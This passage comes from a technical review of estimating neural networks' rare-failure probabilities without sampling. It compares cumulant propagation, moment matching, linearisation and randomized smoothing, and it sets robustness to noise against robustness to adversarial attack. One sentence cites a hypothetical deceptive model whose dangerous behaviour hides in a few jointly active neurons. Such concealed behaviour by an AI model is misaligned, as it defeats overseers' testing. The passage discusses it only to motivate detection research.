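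Those experiments used random ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer. At width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, so going from two layers to eight would multiply the fourth-order error by 256. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way.

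Wu and colleagues count arithmetic operations rather than measure running time. The method is often slower than sampling, partly because small steps that account for few of the operations take up most of the time. They expect better software to close this gap.

To study rare events, they replaced the last activation with a threshold that output 1 if a unit's value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean output is the probability of exceeding 3, which is mathematically the same kind of quantity as a failure probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. At probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times lower than one in 5,695, its relative error was below 30%. Plain sampling would need around six million runs to reach that accuracy.

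The algorithm outperformed every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. Below that, no method was much better than always estimating the probability as zero. A Gaussian with the sampled mean and variance did worse than cumulant propagation, and most of the Gaussian's error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants.

### Untrained and trained networks

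These networks are all untrained, and the method depends on their random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, but that particular higher-order deviations can matter much more in a trained network. The deceptive model in Hilton's example would be an extreme case, because its dangerous behaviour depends on a few neurons being active together.

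The group compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be an algorithm that updates its explanation of the network at every training step and records which deviations to track. They expect this to be much harder and haven't yet shown that it works.

Wu and colleagues ran a small training experiment that hints at the difficulty. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, computing the error with cumulant propagation instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates got worse as the weights stopped being random.

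Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes attempts on trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The group has spent most of its time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a random sequence. The smallest of these takes two numbers as input and has 10 parameters. Its output is linear on each of a few wedge-shaped regions, and it makes mistakes only in a thin sliver between the correct boundary, $x_0 = x_1$, and its own, which is off by about one part in $2^{11}$. The sliver covers $1/(2\pi \times 2^{11})$ of all directions, or about one in 13,000, which closely matches the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get that close.

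The advantage disappears as the models grow. For a model with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, checking every region is already too laborious, but the researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries. For a model with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers, they worked out what several of the 16 hidden units compute, but couldn't turn this into a competitive estimate of the model's accuracy. They have published this model as an open challenge and say that matching sampling on most of the larger models would be a major breakthrough.

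The 432-parameter model is a hard test for estimates from the weights in one respect, because its 4.7% error rate is easy to measure by sampling. Running such a tiny network 10,000 times gives the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points almost instantly. Estimates from the weights would be most useful for failures with probabilities around one in a million or lower, where sampling works poorly. Quadratic logit decomposition beats plain sampling in that range on trained transformers, but it starts with 65,536 samples and uses only the last layer's weights.

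## How accurate analytic propagation is in deep networks

Moment matching gives the exact mean and covariance for a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise, so its accuracy is in question only for deeper networks. Passing the running example's margin through one more ReLU makes the network deeper. At a noise level of 0.5, the output then has a mean of 1.114 and a variance of 0.891. Moment matching gives a mean of 1.123 and a variance of 0.835, while linearisation gives 1 and 1.25.

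Moment matching underestimates the variance by 6% because it replaces the margin with a Gaussian before the last ReLU. This Gaussian has a tail below $-1$ that the true margin lacks, so the last ReLU removes more variance from it than from the true margin.

### Sources of error

With exact formulas and full covariances, replacing non-Gaussian hidden layers with Gaussians is the only source of error in moment matching. Cheaper methods add errors of their own, and ignoring covariances is usually the most damaging shortcut. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* tests this on ten networks with four ReLU layers, trained on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements. The reference is a million random samples. The table gives the overlap between the computed and the true output distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common:

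| Input noise (standard deviation) | Linearisation | Moment matching, approximate covariances | Moment matching, no covariances | Gaussian fitted to 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.261 | 0.808 |
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.219 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.703 | 0.197 | 0.674 |
| 1000 | 0.680 | 0.531 | 0.170 | 0.644 |

Moment matching without covariances fails even at the lowest noise level, where the two methods that keep covariances are almost exact. Linearisation scores slightly better than moment matching with covariances, but the gap is smaller than the variation between networks at noise levels up to 1. The comparison also favours linearisation, because it uses Anqi Wu's approximate covariances for moment matching instead of exact ones, and because it measures overlap, for which linearising a single ReLU is provably optimal. Under the Wasserstein distance, which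 measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, the two methods are about equal.

Truncating the covariance series causes much less error than dropping the covariances. Wright and colleagues checked the series against numerical integration for two ReLUs whose inputs have standard deviation 1, correlation 0.5 and means between $-5$ and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for Anqi Wu's approximation. At a correlation of 1, where the series converges most slowly, four terms give a covariance of 0.336 for inputs with mean zero, and the exact value is 0.341.

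Linearisation has a different weakness, in that the gradient at one input may not represent the rest of the noise distribution. An experiment by Bibi and colleagues illustrates this. They computed the mean logits of LeNet for 5,000 digit images, but linearised the network only at a limited number of representative images and used the nearest one for each image. With 5,000 representatives, the sampled means were on average 0.98 to 1.00 times the computed ones, depending on the logit. With 250, the ratio was between 1.06 and 1.96, so some computed means were only about half as large as the sampled ones. The paper still describes the computed means as very close to the sampled means.

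### Four counterexamples

Kuang and Lin construct four tiny networks, each of which makes one method fail. Their counterexample to linearisation is the network $\sin(x)$, with an input of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The slope at zero is 1, so linearisation gives an output variance of $\sigma^2$. The true variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\sin X) = \tfrac12\big(1 - e^{-2\sigma^2}\big),$$

which never exceeds ½. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the two values are 0.0100 and 0.0099. At $\sigma = 3$, they are 9 and 0.5.

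For one standard Gaussian input, the unscented transformation evaluates the network only at $-\alpha$, 0 and $\alpha$. The network $\sin(\pi x/\alpha)$ is zero at all three points, so the method estimates a variance of zero, although the true variance is 0.499 for $\alpha = \sqrt{3}$.

The diagonal approximation fails on the network described earlier, which copies its input into $m$ hidden units and averages them. With 100 copies, the approximation gives an output variance of 0.01 instead of 1.

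Kuang and Lin's last network defeats their own method. Let $u$ be the step function, and let

$$h = 2u(x), \qquad y = \alpha\, u(h - 3),$$

where $x$ is a standard Gaussian. The hidden value $h$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so it never exceeds 3 and the output is always 0. Since $h$ has mean 1 and variance 1, moment matching replaces it with a Gaussian that exceeds 3 with probability $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. The method therefore gives $y$ a mean of $0.023\alpha$ and a standard deviation of $0.149\alpha$, and both grow without limit as $\alpha$ does.

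The factor $\alpha$ makes this failure look worse than it is, because it stretches the scale of the output. If a positive $y$ means the network has failed, the error in the failure probability is 2.3 percentage points whatever $\alpha$ is. A different threshold can make this error larger. If the threshold is just above 2 instead of 3, the output is still always 0, but the Gaussian exceeds the threshold 16% of the time. Linearisation would do better here. If the input had mean 0.1 instead of 0, it would be exactly right, because the output is constant.

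### Accuracy at low noise

For low noise, Kuang and Lin prove that moment matching is more accurate than linearisation under certain conditions. They measure the error by a smooth distance between the true output $U$ and its approximation $V$,

$$d_4(U, V) = \sup_h \big|\mathbb{E}\,h(U) - \mathbb{E}\,h(V)\big|,$$

where $h$ can be any function whose first four derivatives never exceed 1 in size. If the activation function has bounded derivatives of orders one to four, the error of moment matching falls as the square of the input variance, for any fixed number of layers. Linearisation's error generally falls only in proportion to the variance. Halving the standard deviation of the noise therefore divides the error by about 16 for moment matching and by about 4 for linearisation. Kuang and Lin also observed these rates in an experiment on a deep network with sine activations.

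The difference comes from the curvature term that linearisation omits from the mean. For a unit that behaves like $x + x^2/2$ near the nominal input, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, this term is $\sigma^2/2$. Moment matching gets the mean and variance right, so its largest remaining error comes from the unit's third cumulant, $3\sigma^4 + \sigma^6$.

The smoothness condition covers GELU and sine but excludes ReLU and the step function. For ReLU networks at low noise, the two methods usually give nearly the same result. Unless the nominal input lies exactly on a kink, low noise almost never switches a unit on or off, so linearisation's error falls faster than any power of the variance. At a noise level of 0.1, the two methods agree on the running example's mean margin to more than ten decimal places.

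The theorem also doesn't bound the error in a failure probability. That probability is the average of a function that jumps from 1 to 0 where the margin crosses zero, so the function isn't smooth enough to serve as $h$. The theorem's error bound contains a factor for each layer that depends on the size of the weights, so it may be too large to be useful for a deep network at realistic noise levels.

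### Tests on random networks

To test higher noise levels, Kuang and Lin chose 36 kinds of network with more than one hidden layer, varying the architecture, weights and activation function. They drew one network of each kind and ran it at three noise levels, for a total of 108 tests. They used a Gaussian with the mean and covariance found by sampling as a reference, and computed each method's KL divergence from it, a measure of difference that is zero only if two distributions are identical.

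At the highest noise level, the median ratio of each rival's divergence to that of moment matching was:

| Method | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Unscented transformation, 1995 version | about 33 |
| Linearisation | 340 |
| Unscented transformation, 2002 version | 2,000 |

The 2002 version of the unscented transformation places its points much closer to the nominal input, which probably explains why it did worst. The figure for linearisation leaves out four networks where its divergence wasn't finite. At the lowest noise level, moment matching beat linearisation on all 32 networks with finite results.

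These ratios make the practical difference look larger than it is, because KL divergence grows roughly as the square of a small error. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean, it equals

$$\tfrac12\,(r - 1 - \ln r),$$

where $r$ is the ratio of their variances. A variance that is 20% too large gives a divergence of 0.0088. A divergence 340 times smaller corresponds to a variance that is about 1% too large. Linearisation can therefore be 340 times worse by this measure and still be good enough for many purposes. The measure also covers only errors in the mean and covariance, since the reference is itself a Gaussian, and a median doesn't show how large the worst errors were.

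Wright and colleagues compared moment matching with 75,000 random samples in ReLU networks with random weights, repeating each comparison 200 times. For fully connected networks with layers of 100 units, the sampled variance was on average 1.010 times the computed one with four layers and 1.016 times with eight. For convolutional networks, the ratios were 1.007 and 1.009. Moment matching therefore underestimated the variance by about 1%. It also underestimated the variance in the deeper running example. Doubling the depth increased the errors only moderately in these tests, although the stable-distribution paper warns that errors accumulate exponentially from layer to layer. Random weights are a favourable case, however, because hidden units in wide random networks are only weakly correlated.

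### Tests on trained networks

Bibi and colleagues tested their formulas on a trained LeNet, again with 75,000 samples and 200 repetitions. Wright and colleagues later tested both their own method and that of Bibi and colleagues on a similar digit classifier without pooling layers. The table gives the sampled value divided by the computed one, so a number below 1 means that the formula's answer is too high:

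| Logit | Original LeNet test: mean | Original LeNet test: variance | Retest of the same method: variance | Moment matching with full covariances: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.007 | 0.543 | 1.422 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 1.043 | 0.619 | 1.553 | 1.004 |
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.368 | 1.531 | 1.009 |
| 3 | 1.061 | 0.517 | 1.512 | 1.009 |
| 4 | 0.581 | 0.488 | 1.383 | 1.005 |
| 5 | 0.699 | 0.427 | 1.733 | 1.006 |
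| 6 | 0.999 | 0.480 | 1.382 | 1.004 |
| 7 | 0.990 | 0.446 | 1.500 | 1.009 |
| 8 | 1.001 | 0.448 | 1.453 | 1.005 |
| 9 | 1.164 | 0.593 | 1.557 | 1.004 |

In the original test, seven of the ten computed mean logits are within 10% of the sampled means. The exceptions are the logits for 4, 5 and 9. The computed mean for 4 is 1.7 times the sampled one, though a small absolute error can produce a large ratio if the mean logit is close to zero.

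The variance estimates are much worse, at 1.6 to 2.7 times the true values. Bibi and colleagues find this acceptable because the factor is roughly the same for every logit, and a variance that is correct up to a constant factor is enough for designing noise or training against it. But an error of this size matters when estimating failure probabilities. If the mean margin is three standard deviations above zero, doubling the variance raises the estimated Gaussian failure probability from 0.13% to 1.7%.

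In the retest, the same method gave variances that were too low instead of too high, probably because its variance formula assumes every hidden unit has a mean of zero and so treats each unit as on half of the time. This overstates the variance from units that are mostly off and understates it from units that are mostly on, so the direction of the error depends on the network.

Moment matching with full covariances was within 1% for every logit. The ratio varied little between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. Using 75,000 samples already produces a random error of about 0.5%, so the method must have been accurate on most individual images too. This is good evidence that moment matching can work on a trained network, but the network was small. Wright and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of the covariances between logits, which affect the variance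 of a margin, or include plain linearisation in the comparison. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, by contrast, found errors that were small on average but large at some inputs.

The stable-distribution paper tests linearisation on a larger network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. For 500 images, it compares the computed class probabilities under noise with those estimated from 5,000 samples. The average total variation distance was 0.0007 at a noise level of 0.01 and 0.037 at a noise level of 0.1. A distance of 0.037 means that the computed probability of any class or group of classes was off by at most 3.7 percentage points on average. Linearising without covariances gave distances of 0.003 and 0.049 at the same two noise levels.

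Wright and colleagues found that more accurate covariances improved the predictions of Bayesian neural networks only slightly, and not on every data set. This is weaker evidence about the accuracy of analytic propagation than it may seem, because, as Kuang and Lin point out, training can compensate for a wrong formula. If a formula doubled every variance, the network could learn a variance half as large and still predict correctly.

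Kuang and Lin therefore trained Bayesian networks on eleven data sets by sampling and applied the formulas only afterwards. On the two data sets they highlight, Wright and colleagues' series became more accurate with each added term, and the closed form was closer to the sampled result than any truncated series. The closed form still wasn't exact, because the weights were random too.

### Large perturbations of a smooth function

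Diamzon and Venturi nevertheless find that linearisation stays accurate for large perturbations. Their networks have 1, 5 or 20 layers of 64 leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Each network takes 31 values of a function $f$ and returns 31 values of another function,

$$g(y) = \int_{-1}^{1} \big(f(x)\,y + f(x)f'(x)\sin(\pi y^2)\cos x\big)\,dx.$$

Diamzon and Venturi added independent uniform noise between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ to every input value and drew 100,000 samples for comparison. They report slight discrepancies from $\beta = 1$ upwards, where some of the true output distributions became lopsided and had heavier tails than the computed ones. At $\beta = 1.5$, the computed correlations between outputs were still within 0.05 of the sampled ones.

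Linearisation is exact as long as no unit's input changes sign. Diamzon and Venturi argue that when signs do change, the errors tend to cancel as they pass through the network, and they present an error measure that shrinks as layers are added. However, their formula for it includes only the error that arises in the last layer, not the errors passed on from earlier layers, so it can't show that depth makes linearisation more accurate. Better evidence comes from the output distributions, which agreed with sampling about equally well at every depth.

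The function that the networks learned offers a simpler explanation. The integral above is a quadratic function of $f$, so its slope changes gradually. A network that imitates it closely must have the same gradual slope, even if many of its units switch on or off along the way. For a quadratic output with gradient $\nabla m$ and second-derivative matrix $H$, independent Gaussian noise gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \sigma^2\|\nabla m\|_2^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^4\|H\|_F^2,$$

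where $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $H$. Linearisation omits only the second term, so its variance is accurate if the gradient changes little over the range of the noise. That can be true even when the noise is large compared with the input. In Kuang and Lin's sine example with $\sigma = 3$, by contrast, the output goes through almost two full cycles within two standard deviations of the mean, and the slope at the centre is of no use.

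Diamzon and Venturi's result is compatible with Kuang and Lin's because the two studies tested different functions and used different measures of accuracy. An error too small to see on a plot of two distributions can still be hundreds of times larger than a competing method's when measured by KL divergence. Diamzon and Venturi's result doesn't necessarily hold for classifiers, whose logits may change slope abruptly between an image and the nearest failure. The heavier tails they observed would also matter more for estimating the probability of a rare failure than for estimating a mean or a correlation.

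### Attention, normalisation and large models

The networks in all these tests are fully connected or convolutional. Transformers also have attention layers, which average vectors using weights set by softmax. Neither Kuang and Lin's formulas nor Wright and colleagues' series covers softmax. The series requires a function that acts on each unit separately, but each softmax weight depends on all the attention scores.

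Several steps in an attention layer are hard to handle with moment matching. Each score is a sum of products of random numbers, so it isn't Gaussian, although its mean and variance have exact formulas if the numbers are Gaussian. The mean of a softmax weight has only approximate formulas, such as those of Daunizeau and of Lu and colleagues. The layer then multiplies these weights by vectors that depend on the same noisy input, so moment matching also requires the covariances between the weights and the vectors.

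Linearisation works on any differentiable layer, including attention, but it can miss a sudden shift of weight from one token to another. Suppose an attention layer takes a weighted average of two tokens' values, 1 and 0, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Linearisation gives the output a mean of 0.993 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The true values are about 0.92 and 0.17, because in 5% of draws the second token has the higher score and gets most of the weight.

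After training, batch normalisation normally shifts and rescales each unit using fixed numbers. It is then an affine map, as the stable-distribution paper notes, and the formulas handle it exactly. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, divides by the standard deviation of the layer's current values. This makes it a nonlinear function of all the units at once, like softmax, so the activation formulas don't cover it.

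Max pooling is easier to include. Wright and colleagues cite work that rewrites pooling as a sequence of linear and ReLU steps. For two values, the identity is

$$\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a),$$

which Kuang and Lin's formula for residual layers covers. Taking the largest of four values requires two such steps in a row, with a Gaussian approximation in between.

Kuang and Lin did not test their method on large problems. In their overview of earlier work, every method from 2025, including one by Bergna and colleagues for already trained networks, either linearises the network or ignores covariances. The largest network in the comparisons above is ResNet-18, and moment matching with covariances was too computationally demanding to run on it, according to the stable-distribution paper.

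Anyone who linearises a larger model can check the result by sampling at a few inputs. If the output is roughly Gaussian, 10,000 runs are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 0.7%. Checking the probability of a rare failure would take far more runs.

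## Whether robustness to noise says anything about an adversary

An ordinarily trained image classifier can be almost immune to weak noise and still have no resistance to attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 networks, took the CIFAR-10 images that a standard ResNet-18 classified correctly and added a random change of up to 0.03 to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network kept the right answer 97.64% of the time. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0.0%. (The first author here is Yi Zhang, not Andi Zhang, the first author of *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*.)

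Some researchers conclude from results like this that noise tests are useless for security. Others answer that the noise was too weak, and that the error rate under stronger noise indicates roughly how close the nearest adversarial perturbation is. Both groups start from the same calculation for a linear classifier.

### Random and chosen directions

For a linear margin $m(x) = w^\top x + b$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w^\top\delta$. An attacker who can choose any $\delta$ of length $r$ points it in the direction opposite to $w$ and lowers the margin by $r\|w\|_2$.

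For a random direction, turn the axes so that $w$ lies along the first one. The change is then $\|w\|_2\,\delta_1$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $\delta$ add up to $r^2$, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $r^2/d$. A typical change is therefore

$$\frac{r\,\|w\|_2}{\sqrt d}.$$

A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so an adversarial perturbation does about 55 times as much damage as random noise of the same length. For a 224-by-224 image, the factor is 388. The running example has only two inputs and a factor of 1.4, which is why its failures are so easy to find with noise.

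These factors make accidental failures extremely rare. If the boundary is flat and at distance $D$, the share of random perturbations of length $r$ that cross it is about $\Phi(-\sqrt{d}\,D/r)$. With $d = 3{,}072$ inputs, $D = 0.23$ and $r = 1$, that share is less than one in $10^{36}$, even though the perturbations are more than four times as long as an attacker needs.

The gap is wider still when the limit applies to each pixel. An attacker who can change every value by $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Uniform noise with the same limit gives the margin a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt3$. If the weights look like draws from a Gaussian, the attack lowers the margin by about 77 of these standard deviations for a CIFAR-10 image. A linear classifier therefore needs a margin of about 77 standard deviations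 to withstand the attack, but only 2.3 to withstand 99% of noise draws. A score of 97.64% is thus no evidence of resistance to an attack with the same limit.

### Curved boundaries

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the factor $\sqrt d$ to networks whose decision boundaries curve only slightly. A decision boundary is the surface where two classes' logits are equal. To define its curvature $\kappa$, the paper considers the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it. The curvature is $\kappa = 1/q$, where $q$ is the radius of the smallest such ball over all points and both sides.

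If the shortest distance to the boundary is $r$, a random direction typically reaches a flat boundary after a distance of about $\sqrt d\,r$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature $\kappa$ bends away from the flat one by about $\kappa(\sqrt d\,r)^2/2 = \kappa d r^2/2$. This is small compared with $r$ only if $\kappa r$ is well below $2/d$, so the boundary must be flatter for networks with more inputs for this distance to remain accurate. The condition in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem has the same form.

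Fawzi and colleagues also consider partly random attacks, in which the attacker is given a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space and picks the worst perturbation inside it. The perturbation needed to change the network's classification is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one in the whole space. The attack is random noise when $m = 1$ and an ordinary adversarial attack when $m = d$. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the perturbation has to be only about ten times as long as the shortest one, and may still be too faint to see. They demonstrate this by hiding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph, which a network then classifies as a pineapple.

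Fawzi and colleagues tested four image networks on 1,000 images each, using subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. On average, the perturbations they found were between 1.00 and 1.10 times as long as the formula predicts. This is good evidence for the formula when attackers are partly random, but the experiments didn't cover purely random noise, for which the theory is also much weaker. Even for a flat boundary, the theorem only places the required length between 0.31 and 33 times $\sqrt d\,r$, with 90% probability, because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary. For a curved boundary and a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem's 80% guarantee requires a radius of curvature at least 17 million times the distance to the boundary, compared with about 1,200 times for the 1% subspace. The researchers checked the flatness of real boundaries only by plotting two-dimensional slices.

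### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby errors

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the factor $\sqrt d$ cancels. The margin's standard deviation is $\sigma\|w\|_2$, and a linear classifier at distance $D$ from the boundary fails with probability $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$. Solving for the distance gives

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

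Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula to argue that adversarial examples are to be expected when a model makes errors on noisy images. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image at a noise level of 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original. With 3,072 inputs, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. The formula is also accurate on the running example, where the true distance is 0.447. The failure probability of 18.4% at a noise level of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.450, and 3.9 failures in a million at 0.1 give 0.447.

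To test the formula on trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which 1% of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, and compared it with the distance $D$ to the nearest error that PGD could find. Some of the networks were trained with noise and one with adversarial examples. Most images were close to the linear prediction $D = 2.33\sigma$. Noise training and adversarial training both increased $\sigma$ and $D$, but noise training had more effect on $\sigma$ and adversarial training had more effect on $D$. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

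The agreement is looser for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the model classified 0.21% of noisy copies as frogs at a noise level of 0.04. The formula puts the nearest "frog" error at a distance of about 0.11 (the paper prints 0.081), and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But the same photograph also had an "indri" error at 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error can be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

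One part of the argument doesn't depend on linearity. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if any classifier errs on a share $\mu < \tfrac12$ of noisy inputs, at least half of the noisy inputs are within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This bound doesn't apply to the clean input. For example, if a network errs only on inputs more than 5.71 away from a particular image, about 1% of the image's noisy copies fail at a noise level of 0.1. A typical copy is only 0.16 from an error, as the inequality allows, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error. With a linear classifier that had the same error rate, it would be 0.23 away.

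A noise test gives little information about the distance to the nearest error unless the noise is strong enough to cause some errors. For a linear classifier, a million runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the nearest error is at least $4.5\sigma$ away, one twelfth of the length of the noise in a CIFAR-10 image. A billion such runs raise this bound only to $5.8\sigma$. Increasing the noise is much more informative than running more samples.

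Noise tests also help detect gradient masking. Ford and colleagues report that error rates on randomly corrupted images distinguish defences that work from those that only make the gradient vanish, since a noise test doesn't use the gradient.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns the linear formula into a guarantee by changing the classifier. The new classifier, $g$, runs the original network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tight form of the guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

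Suppose that under noise of level $\sigma$ the network gives the leading class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. The proof goes as follows:

1. An attacker shifts the input by a vector of length $s$, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same vector.
2. Among all regions of input space that contain a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, a half-space facing away from the shift loses the most. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.
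3. The leading class therefore keeps a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s/\sigma)$.
4. By the same argument, the runner-up rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + s/\sigma)$.
5. The leading class stays ahead as long as the first number is larger than the second, that is, as long as $s$ is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius $R$ is $0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$. An attacker cannot change the vote with any perturbation of smaller $\ell_2$ norm. With two classes, $R$ equals the distance that Ford and colleagues' formula gives for a linear classifier. That formula was only an approximation for the original network, but it gives a proven guarantee for the vote.

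The certificate does not cover the original network's own answer. In the running example at a noise level of 0.5, the correct class gets 81.6% of the votes, so the vote is safe up to 0.450, slightly beyond the distance of 0.447 at which the network itself fails. The gap would be much larger if the network also had the tiny disc of failures from the discussion of multilevel splitting. That disc is only 0.14 from the nominal input but contains only about two in a million noisy copies. The certified radius would therefore stay at 0.450, while an attacker could make the network itself fail with a perturbation of about 0.14.

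Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the vote and run the network many times per prediction. The vote shares are also estimates. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, one can say with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.8\sigma$. Larger radii need stronger noise, and the network must still recognise images under that noise. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical $\ell_2$ norm of 28, so the certified radius of 1.16 is again a small fraction of that. A radius of 1.16 also covers every change of up to 5/255 per colour value, because such changes have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.09.

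### Networks that pass noise tests and fail attacks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues argue the opposite in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023). They analyse a simple model with many inputs in which, with high probability, an accurate classifier is both stable under random perturbations and easy to attack. On trained image networks, they find that even large random noise does not trigger the errors that small adversarial perturbations cause. They conclude that adding noise during training or testing is an inefficient way to remove or detect adversarial examples.

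This is compatible with the linear formula. A boundary at distance 0.23 produces 1% errors at a noise level of 0.1, but fewer than one in a trillion at a level of 0.03, too few for any test to find. When boundaries are curved, small pockets of errors, like the disc above, can be very close to an input and still have almost no probability at any noise level. Frequent errors under noise are therefore a fairly good sign that an attacker will find an error nearby, but an absence of errors under noise is weak evidence of safety.

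### Training on propagated noise

Analytic propagation can get around part of this problem. With two classes, linearisation puts the probability of a correct answer at

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sigma\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}\right).$$

$m/\|\nabla m\|_2$ is the distance from the input to the decision boundary of the linearised network. A training method that raises this probability therefore pushes the boundary away from the input, even when failures are too rare to sample. This may also explain why a penalty on the output's variance improved robustness to attacks in experiments that Alfadly and colleagues cite.

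*Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* tests this kind of training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It compares the correct class with every other class using the probability above, and trains a separate network for each assumed input standard deviation, from $10^{-9}$ to $10^4$. Under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255, the best network trained with full covariances was 85% accurate, compared with 14% for ordinary training.

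The paper also reports a contrary result for networks trained without covariances. These became robust to Gaussian noise only when the assumed standard deviation was rather small, and to attacks only when it was rather large. This is weaker evidence of a conflict between the two kinds of robustness than it appears, because without covariances the computed spread shrinks from layer to layer and no longer measures the distance to the boundary. The result may therefore reflect that approximation more than the effect of noise.

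The 85% also needs some caution because PGD is the only attack used, although the paper guards against the crudest form of gradient masking by counting any attack that meets a zero gradient as a success. The perturbation limit of 16/255, or 0.063, is also much smaller than the 0.3 that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* uses for the same digits. The paper itself says that its method is less robust than adversarial training, which trains a network on the perturbations that an attack finds.

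### Attackers as probability distributions

A fixed noise distribution can't represent an attacker, but a choice of distribution can. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean inputs. The attacker replaces it with another distribution $Q$ within a given Wasserstein distance. To compute this distance, one pairs each clean input $X$ with a perturbed input $X'$ and picks the cheapest pairing:

$$W_2(Q, P) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|X' - X\|_2^2}, \qquad W_\infty(Q, P) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \big(\text{largest } \|X' - X\|_2\big).$$

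The first version limits the average squared length of the perturbations, so the attacker can make large changes to a few inputs and leave the rest alone. In the running example, suppose $P$ puts all its probability on $(1, 0)$, whose squared distance to the nearest failure is 0.2. Under the limit $W_2 \le \rho$, the attacker can move a share $\rho^2/0.2$ of the probability to the boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on both coordinates corresponds to $\rho^2 = 0.02$. This noise causes failures in about four draws in a million, while the worst distribution under the same limit causes failures in one draw in ten.

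The second version limits every perturbation separately, and this recovers the ordinary attack. For a loss $L$, in which each input keeps its correct label,

$$\max_{W_\infty(Q,P) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L(X')] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} L(X + \delta)\Big].$$

The left side can't be larger, because no input moves further than $r$, so its loss can't exceed the maximum on the right. It can't be smaller, because the attacker may move every input to its own worst point. Adversarial training minimises the right side, which equals one minus the robust accuracy if $L$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

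In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018), Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi use the $W_2$ version and replace the hard budget with a price $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance. The problem then splits into one search per input,

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x + \delta) - \gamma\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

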